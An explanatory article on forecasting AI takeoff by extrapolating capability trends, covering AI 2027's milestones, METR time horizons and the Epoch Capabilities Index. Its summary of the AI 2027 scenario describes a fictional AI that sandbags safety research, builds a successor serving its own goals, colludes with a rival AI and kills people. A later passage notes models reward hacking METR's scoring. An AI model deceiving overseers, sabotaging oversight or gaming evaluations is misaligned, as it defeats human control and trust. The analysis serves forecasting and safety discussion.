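# Forecasting AI takeoff by extrapolating capability trends

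## What do takeoff timelines predict?

Forecasters of AI takeoff measure how AI capabilities have grown over the past several years, extend the trend, and estimate when AI will reach some level that matters. That level is usually the automation of AI research, or the point at which AI outperforms people at all intellectual work. Automated research gets special attention because an AI that can do it can help build its own successor, and progress may then speed up sharply. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), is the best-known of these forecasts. The scenario describes, month by month, the automation of AI research and its aftermath. Most of the team works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI.

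A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, though in conversation people shorten it to a single year. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Someone who expects takeoff to start late can still expect it to be fast, so forecasters usually give separate estimates for its start and its speed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median date for the automation of coding at mid-2032, with a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

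### Time until what?

Much confusion about timelines comes from people timing different things. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six, and any of them might lie behind a remark that "it" will happen in 2028:

1. Someone develops an AI system with a particular capability.
2. AI has some particular effect on the physical world.
3. The world passes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice.
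4. AI takes over AI research, with people effectively out of the loop.
5. AI takes over visibly and is clearly in charge.
6. Every human being is dead.

Trend extrapolation most directly predicts capabilities, which the AI Futures Project has divided into milestones with fairly exact definitions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's 2025 model turns this into a test. An AI passes if, using 5% of a present-day company's computing power, it could replace all the company's human coders and the project would move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

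Besides coding, research requires skill at choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results, which forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both coding skill and research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the SAR threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

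The remaining milestones involve abilities beyond AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Under the 2025 model, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For this milestone, the AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

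These are all thought experiments about replacing staff. No company is likely to run them, so observers will have to infer from other evidence when an AI could pass them.

Forecasters who agree about everything else can still give different years if they have different milestones in mind. Suppose two forecasters both think a SAR will more likely than not arrive in 2027, and both give a 40% chance that a TED-AI arrives before 2028. These beliefs fit the November 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, who expected a SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave chances of 35% to 65% for a TED-AI before 2028. If a journalist asks both forecasters when AI will match human experts, the one thinking of research will answer 2027, while the one thinking of all white-collar work will answer 2028 or later.

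Surveys show the same effect on a much larger scale. A RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but it is hard to believe that deployment alone accounts for the 69-year gap. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Agreeing on definitions would not end the argument either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

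### Why the most likely year can be an early one

A timeline's probability distribution usually has a long tail on the late side, because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed for decades.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median, the date by which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030.

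Other percentiles describe the rest of the distribution. The 10th percentile, for example, is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival. Lifland's December 2025 distribution had its 10th percentile at mid-2027, its median five years later at mid-2032, and its 90th percentile more than fifty years after that, at 2085. Forecasters can also revise their medians substantially before the milestone arrives. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

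The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a mode, meaning the single most likely year. When the scenario was published, its authors' modes for its coding milestone were 2027 or 2028, and their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers took the title as a simple prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the *AI 2027* website to correct this.

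### From a trend to a date

The forecasts in this field differ a good deal in their details, but the basic extrapolation has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of AI capability that has a history.
2. Fit a curve to the past measurements.
3. Choose a threshold, the value of the measure that corresponds to the milestone.
4. Extend the curve to the threshold and read off the date.

*AI 2027*, for example, extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures Project started the curve at 30 minutes, with a first doubling time of four months, and assumed that each further doubling would be 15% easier. It set the threshold for a coder better than any human at a little over one year of work at an 80% success rate.

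A time horizon of 30 minutes must double 12 times to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. If every doubling takes four months, starting in April 2025, this takes 48 months and ends in April 2029. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, it takes about 23 months and ends in March 2027, the month given in the scenario. The full model has other parts, including the effect of AI on the speed of research. Still, the date depends heavily on step 2, since two curves with the same starting point and threshold give dates about two years apart. Step 3 is no more certain. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

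Forecasters extrapolated computing power before they had a measured capability worth extrapolating. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated when computers would match the human brain in operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, which he later revised to 2040. In the 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. Cotra also converted expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent computing power, giving a combined measure called effective compute, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept this kind of anchor and added a feedback effect, in which research speeds up as AI automates a growing share of research tasks. The model gave 2040 with Davidson's settings, and gives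 the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project considered benchmark results better evidence than comparisons with the brain, and used them to estimate how much effective compute automation would require. This anchor is also uncertain, because someone has to judge what benchmark score amounts to automation, but each new model provides more scores.

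### The *AI 2027* scenario

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, that is a few months behind it. AI agents go from clumsy to useful through 2025 and 2026, and by early 2026 they make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Its authors based this part largely on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks, and considered it much better grounded than what follows. Progress speeds up further in 2027. The multipliers below compare the speed of algorithmic progress with what people would achieve without AI.

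| 2027 | Stage that OpenBrain's AI reaches |
|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments; progress triples |
| March | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder and runs as 200,000 copies; 4 times |
| June | Most human researchers can no longer contribute usefully; 10 times |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher; 25 times |
| September | Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person; 50 times |
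| November | Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best human at AI research |
| December | Superintelligence |

The superhuman coder, as defined in March, is a harder milestone than today's Automated Coder because it also required great speed and many cheap copies. The scenario's version of the SAR is harder than today's version for the same reason.

Only the March date comes from extending a capability measure to a threshold. For each later step, the AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers would need unaided, then shortened that time to account for AI assistance. It assumed that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take about 3.5 years of unaided human work, with AI multiplying the pace by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end. If the multiplier grows exponentially, this step takes about four months; in the story it takes five. The project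 considered all of these numbers highly uncertain. It thought that the full progression in 2027, from an AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

China steals Agent-2 in February, which tightens the race. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to it, as though it had been putting effort into sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario splits into two versions from there.

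In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. During 2028 it directs the building of a robot economy that makes a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal with each other, disguised as a peace treaty. In mid-2030 the AI kills people by releasing a dozen biological weapons in major cities. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critique of the scenario, quotes this passage.

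In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and moves to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. It gains only a few months, but that is enough for humans to stay in control. Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team had trouble writing a realistic good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months. He also agreed that humanity is luckier in this ending than it should expect to be.

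Lifland said that the AI 2027 team aimed for the most likely course on the big questions, then filled in details that were each improbable. He recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs develop perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The whole sequence must be less likely still, so a reader can reject the bioweapons or the treaty and still accept the capability forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares that forecast with measured progress, which it initially put at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

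Even read literally, the race ending does not give a single date for catastrophe. AI has taken over AI research by September 2027, and superintelligence arrives that December, which the narrator calls probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control of their future. Human deaths follow two and a half years later. AXRP's guest explained the delay by saying that the AIs are in no rush and first make sure they could survive without people. Life looks good in the meantime. In the story's 2028, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and people laugh at the AI safety community for having predicted disasters that did not happen.

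## How is an AI capability trend measured?

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and plots the length of task each AI can complete against the AI's release date. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures show fast, fairly steady growth, but they use different units. The steepness of METR's line also depends partly on which tasks METR includes and whom it times.

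### From tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps in a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the last 7 are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. Every task is self-contained, and software scores the result.

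METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, if one engineer finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For the 21 tasks without human times, they used researchers' estimates.

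Each AI then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's more recent practice. The AI works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its interaction with them. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the AI has to match human performance to succeed.

AI systems usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each AI's results:

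p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the AI's time horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. The AI therefore has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the AI's record.

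Suppose an AI has an h of one hour and a β of 0.6, with logarithms in base 2. The formula gives it a 97% chance of success on a one-minute task, 77% at 15 minutes, 50% at one hour, 23% at four hours and 8% at 16 hours. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

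To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. If the AI in the example came out in January and a successor with a four-hour horizon came out in September, the horizon doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. An exponential curve fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, but forecasters disagree about whether it will continue to.

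A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its measurements. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

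### Three versions, three doubling times

The 2025 study covered 12 frontier models released since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, the oldest, had a time horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Time horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Models from 2024 alone gave a shorter doubling time of 143 days, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in this recent trend because they fitted it to so few models.

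In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, although METR reused earlier results for the oldest models.

The new suite was adequate for only a few months. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. They added tasks that would take people much longer than those in the earlier suite, and some open-ended tasks. Models still trail people in judgment on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot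 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week.

| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 207 days, for models since 2019 | 3.4 times |
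| January 2026 | 228 | 131 days, for models since 2023 | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | Adds much longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

At the March 2025 rate, AI horizons would grow from one hour to about 11 hours in two years. At the November 2026 rate, they would grow to about 100 hours. Some of the change shown in the table probably comes from AI progress speeding up. But the versions also cover different periods and use different tasks, and new tasks can change the doubling time even when the AI systems stay the same.

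### How new tasks change old results

In January 2026, METR could compare the doubling times from its old and new task suites because it had tested mostly the same models on both. For models released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones gave 131. For models released since 2024, the old tasks gave 109 days and the new ones gave 89. METR had also switched testing software, but its comparisons showed that this made little difference.

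The line became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can happen without a strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new suite an improvement overall.

The new doubling time of 131 days falls just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This would be more reassuring if the two suites didn't share most of their tasks, because the interval estimates how much the result might vary with an entirely new set.

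Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half of what their own tasks gave for a similar period. They suspected that the benchmark's estimates of human completion times explained part of the gap. These estimates were for engineers who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code, and were especially low for the easiest tasks compared with the times of METR's contractors. Low times on easy tasks reduce the horizons of weaker, older models, which makes growth look faster.

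### Who is the human in "human time"?

Timing people on tasks that last a day or more is slow and expensive, and the people often fail. In the 2025 study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. METR has therefore relied more on estimated times as its tasks have grown longer. It had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of at least eight hours in the original suite, but for only 5 of the 31 in Time Horizon 1.1. The newest models' horizons depend most on these long tasks.

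Even a measured time depends on who does the task. In an experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take someone who knew the project about 30 to 90 minutes. METR therefore compares its time horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer with little background.

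A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates how much uncertainty in human times matters. METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. A person who fails at a task would presumably have needed more time, so leaving failures out makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failures raised the AI systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by about the typical difference between people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

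The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also multiplies every AI's horizon by that amount, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The same thing happens when METR picks tasks that are unusually easy for their length, since this helps all the models. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any particular model's time horizon.

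An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If the estimates for tasks over eight hours were all twice as long as they should be, GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes would hardly change, but the newest models' horizons would be too long by up to a factor of two. If METR instead gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

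### When an AI solves almost everything

To find an AI's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If the AI solves most of the longest tasks, there is very little evidence about where the crossing is. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did solve most of them. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. The ends of this interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

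Despite the wide interval, the tests showed that Opus 4.6 was very capable. By Cotra's count, METR's data had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. The tests could not show much more than that. METR had added long tasks only a few weeks earlier, partly to solve this problem. Those tasks reduced the upper limit for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but the range was wide again for Opus 4.6.

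Because there are so few tasks at the top of the range, each success there matters a lot. Some apparent successes are reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flaw in the scoring software to pass without doing the work. METR searches for suspicious attempts automatically and by hand, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. Some of the tasks that it revised or dropped for Time Horizon 1.1 were too easy to cheat on. A model's published horizon therefore depends partly on human judgment about which solutions were legitimate.

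Adding longer tasks helps, but at some point it may stop making sense to measure tasks by length. METR only counts coherent pieces of work that people cannot easily split up. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task, whereas debugging a complicated system can count as a long one, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Cotra points out that few projects of a month or more are like this. Human teams routinely split them into parts that they work on at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, and a horizon of 800 hours would indicate little more capability than one of 80 hours.

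Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Someone has to divide the project up, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs the whole picture might take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, which might be a better guide to how hard a big project is. This has become a practical question now that leading models can do a working week's work.

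### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by using many benchmarks at once. Older tests separate weak models from each other, harder ones separate strong models, and models that have taken both connect the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They fit the following formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

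score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula closely resembles METR's, with capability in place of the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. Since there are no human times to use, the fit estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores alone. A benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks. This kind of method, called item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people.

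The estimated capabilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to all of them would leave every predicted score the same, and so would doubling them all while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, explains that the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points on the index are therefore half the distance between those two models, and do not stand for a number of hours or months, or for a share of anyone's job.

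The index rises quite steadily over time, even though the fit uses no release dates. Frontier capability grew by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is very roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the public scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used for the conversion. A forecaster can divide a gap in points by this rate to estimate how long it will take to close, but the estimate assumes the rate stays constant.

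To convert capability C into a time horizon, Ho and colleagues compared their results with METR's and fitted a second formula, in which the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58). They put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which gives horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours. METR's January 2026 estimates are 3.5 minutes and just over three and a half hours. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. The agreement is good evidence that both charts reflect the same general progress, but it can't confirm that METR's time horizons are right, because the formula is based on METR's data.

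The index also reduces each model to a single number, though AI companies emphasize different skills. Anthropic's models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, since few models have done well on them yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-scoring models in November 2026.

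### Are equal steps on the chart equal steps in ability?

A rise in temperature from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 30 to 31. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, a chart can show a large jump where AI improved only a little, or a small one where it improved a lot. METR's formula assumes that time horizons avoid this problem, at least on METR's own tasks. It assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

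In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can never fall but can otherwise take whatever shape fits the results. All the AI systems share the same curve. In a more elaborate version, each task also has its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, its family of similar tasks, and which AI systems solved it.

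The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two or three. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

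A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on data not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time, and predicted the results for the fifth. Both versions of their curve had better average scores than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AI systems, the straight-line and flexible versions nearly coincide.

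Six attempts at one task give much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, because an AI that solves a task once will usually solve it again. If attempts were independent, the straight-line version would predict that an AI gets the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's main finding that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their methods, like METR's, use release dates only for plotting. Human time is still a good predictor of difficulty across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Unexpectedly, these scores, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own time horizons do. METR's line therefore seems to track AI ability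 on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Those labels matter for forecasting when AI will be able to do a task of a given length. Nguyen and Fithian worked with tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty levels off for tasks of between a week and a month, horizons could pass quickly through that range with little improvement in AI. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while AI continues to improve at its usual pace. The one-year threshold in *AI 2027* is well beyond the tasks on which anyone has checked the conversion between difficulty and length.

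## How does a trend become a date?

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026 and wants to know when horizons will reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. The forecaster has to work out how many doublings that takes and how long they will last. The number of doublings is

n = log₂(threshold ÷ starting horizon)

Going from a 12-hour time horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, and going from 12 hours to a working year takes 7.4. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023, it reaches a working year in 2.6 years, around October 2028. If it doubles every 196 days, as METR (2026) found for the whole period since 2019, it gets there in 4.0 years, in January 2030.

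Growth could also be superexponential. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 118 days, the third 106 and the eighth 63. The year-long horizon is then about 1.9 years away. With this pattern, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 years, so the formula gives an infinite time horizon in September 2029.

| Doubling time | Horizon on November 20, 2026 | Working month | Working year |
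|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 33 hours | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | 55 hours | June 2027 | October 2028 |
| 131 days at first, then 10% shorter each time | 61 hours | April 2027 | January 2028 |

When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements on November 20, the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week, according to reporting that Faisal cites. This is between the predictions of the two constant rates, but it doesn't show which was closer, because after nine and a half months the predictions are only 0.7 doublings apart, less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. METR plots models by release date, so a model released in early September, for example, should be compared with predictions of 25 and 36 hours. METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months would predict 45 hours for the same model.

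The starting point is uncertain too. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which puts the year-long horizon 1.8 to 3.1 years away at 131 days per doubling. METR first reported about 14.5 hours and corrected this to 12 in March 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That correction alone moves the date by five weeks. Starting from the newest model also makes the forecast depend on whether that model is ahead of the trend. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 led at about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Opus 4.6, the 196-day rate gives about 38 hours by the same date.

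An error in the starting horizon shifts every later date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time shifts more distant dates by more. Metavert reports a METR fit with a doubling time of 129 days and a confidence interval from 104 to 158. Across that interval, the date of the month-long horizon varies by about seven months and the date of the year-long horizon by about 13. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. The 131-day trend began with models from 2023, so by this rule, in early 2026 it would probably last about three more years, just long enough for the horizon to reach a working year.

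### How long a horizon is long enough?

A working year is a convenient threshold, but METR's data don't show that it corresponds to an Automated Coder. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The AI Futures Project says he did so because Opus 4.6 was impressive. The cut removes 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. He had also just shortened that doubling time from 5.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Opus 4.6 therefore brought his date forward in three ways, by raising the starting horizon, supporting a shorter doubling time and lowering the threshold.

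The date also depends on the required success rate. The 50% horizon is four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of 2 to 2.6 doublings. In the worked example, requiring 80% success on year-long tasks delays the date by nine to eleven months, from October 2028 to the summer of 2029.

Forecasters have disagreed by much more than this. For the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, Lifland chose a threshold of ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. These are 6.3 doublings apart, or 2.3 years if each doubling takes 131 days. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month might be enough, or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. That range covers ten doublings, which would take more than three years even at his fast rate.

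A forecaster can also look for the point when AI starts to speed up research noticeably, which should come sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, estimates that the fast trend would produce six-month horizons by early 2028. Its author thinks this would probably let AI companies do research about twice as fast. Progress would then accelerate, and broadly human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029.

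### Why might doublings get faster?

The main argument for superexponential growth is that with a constant doubling time, time horizons get very long but never become infinite. An AI that is better than people at software tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon if there were no length at which its success rate dropped to 50%. The AI Futures Project concludes that if such an AI is ever going to exist, the doublings have to speed up at some point.

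The argument does not establish when the speedup begins. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reach ten years and only then accelerate, in which case the 7.4 doublings in the worked example would take the full 131 days each. The argument also depends on METR's use of a fixed success rate. People often fail at long tasks too, so an AI that outperformed everyone but still failed at 60% of year-long projects would have a finite 50% horizon.

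Measured doubling times have fallen. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's figure from November 2026 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The superexponential curve in the worked example gives 102 days for that date, so the recent measurements fit the curve fairly well.

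They also fit a one-time change. Around 2024, AI companies began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This compute could grow very quickly while it was a small part of a company's training compute, but once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned toward this explanation, partly because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that nobody expects to be superexponential. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, and predicts that the growth of horizons will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026.

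Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons could have risen quickly without a matching gain in ability. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

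One steep version of the superexponential curve has already failed. The chart published with *AI 2027* had 80% horizons reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes that August, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out the gap, which would have taken more than three doublings in under five months to close. The AI Futures Project later counted the slow progress of 80% horizons as a reason to move its coding date back by about 0.6 years.

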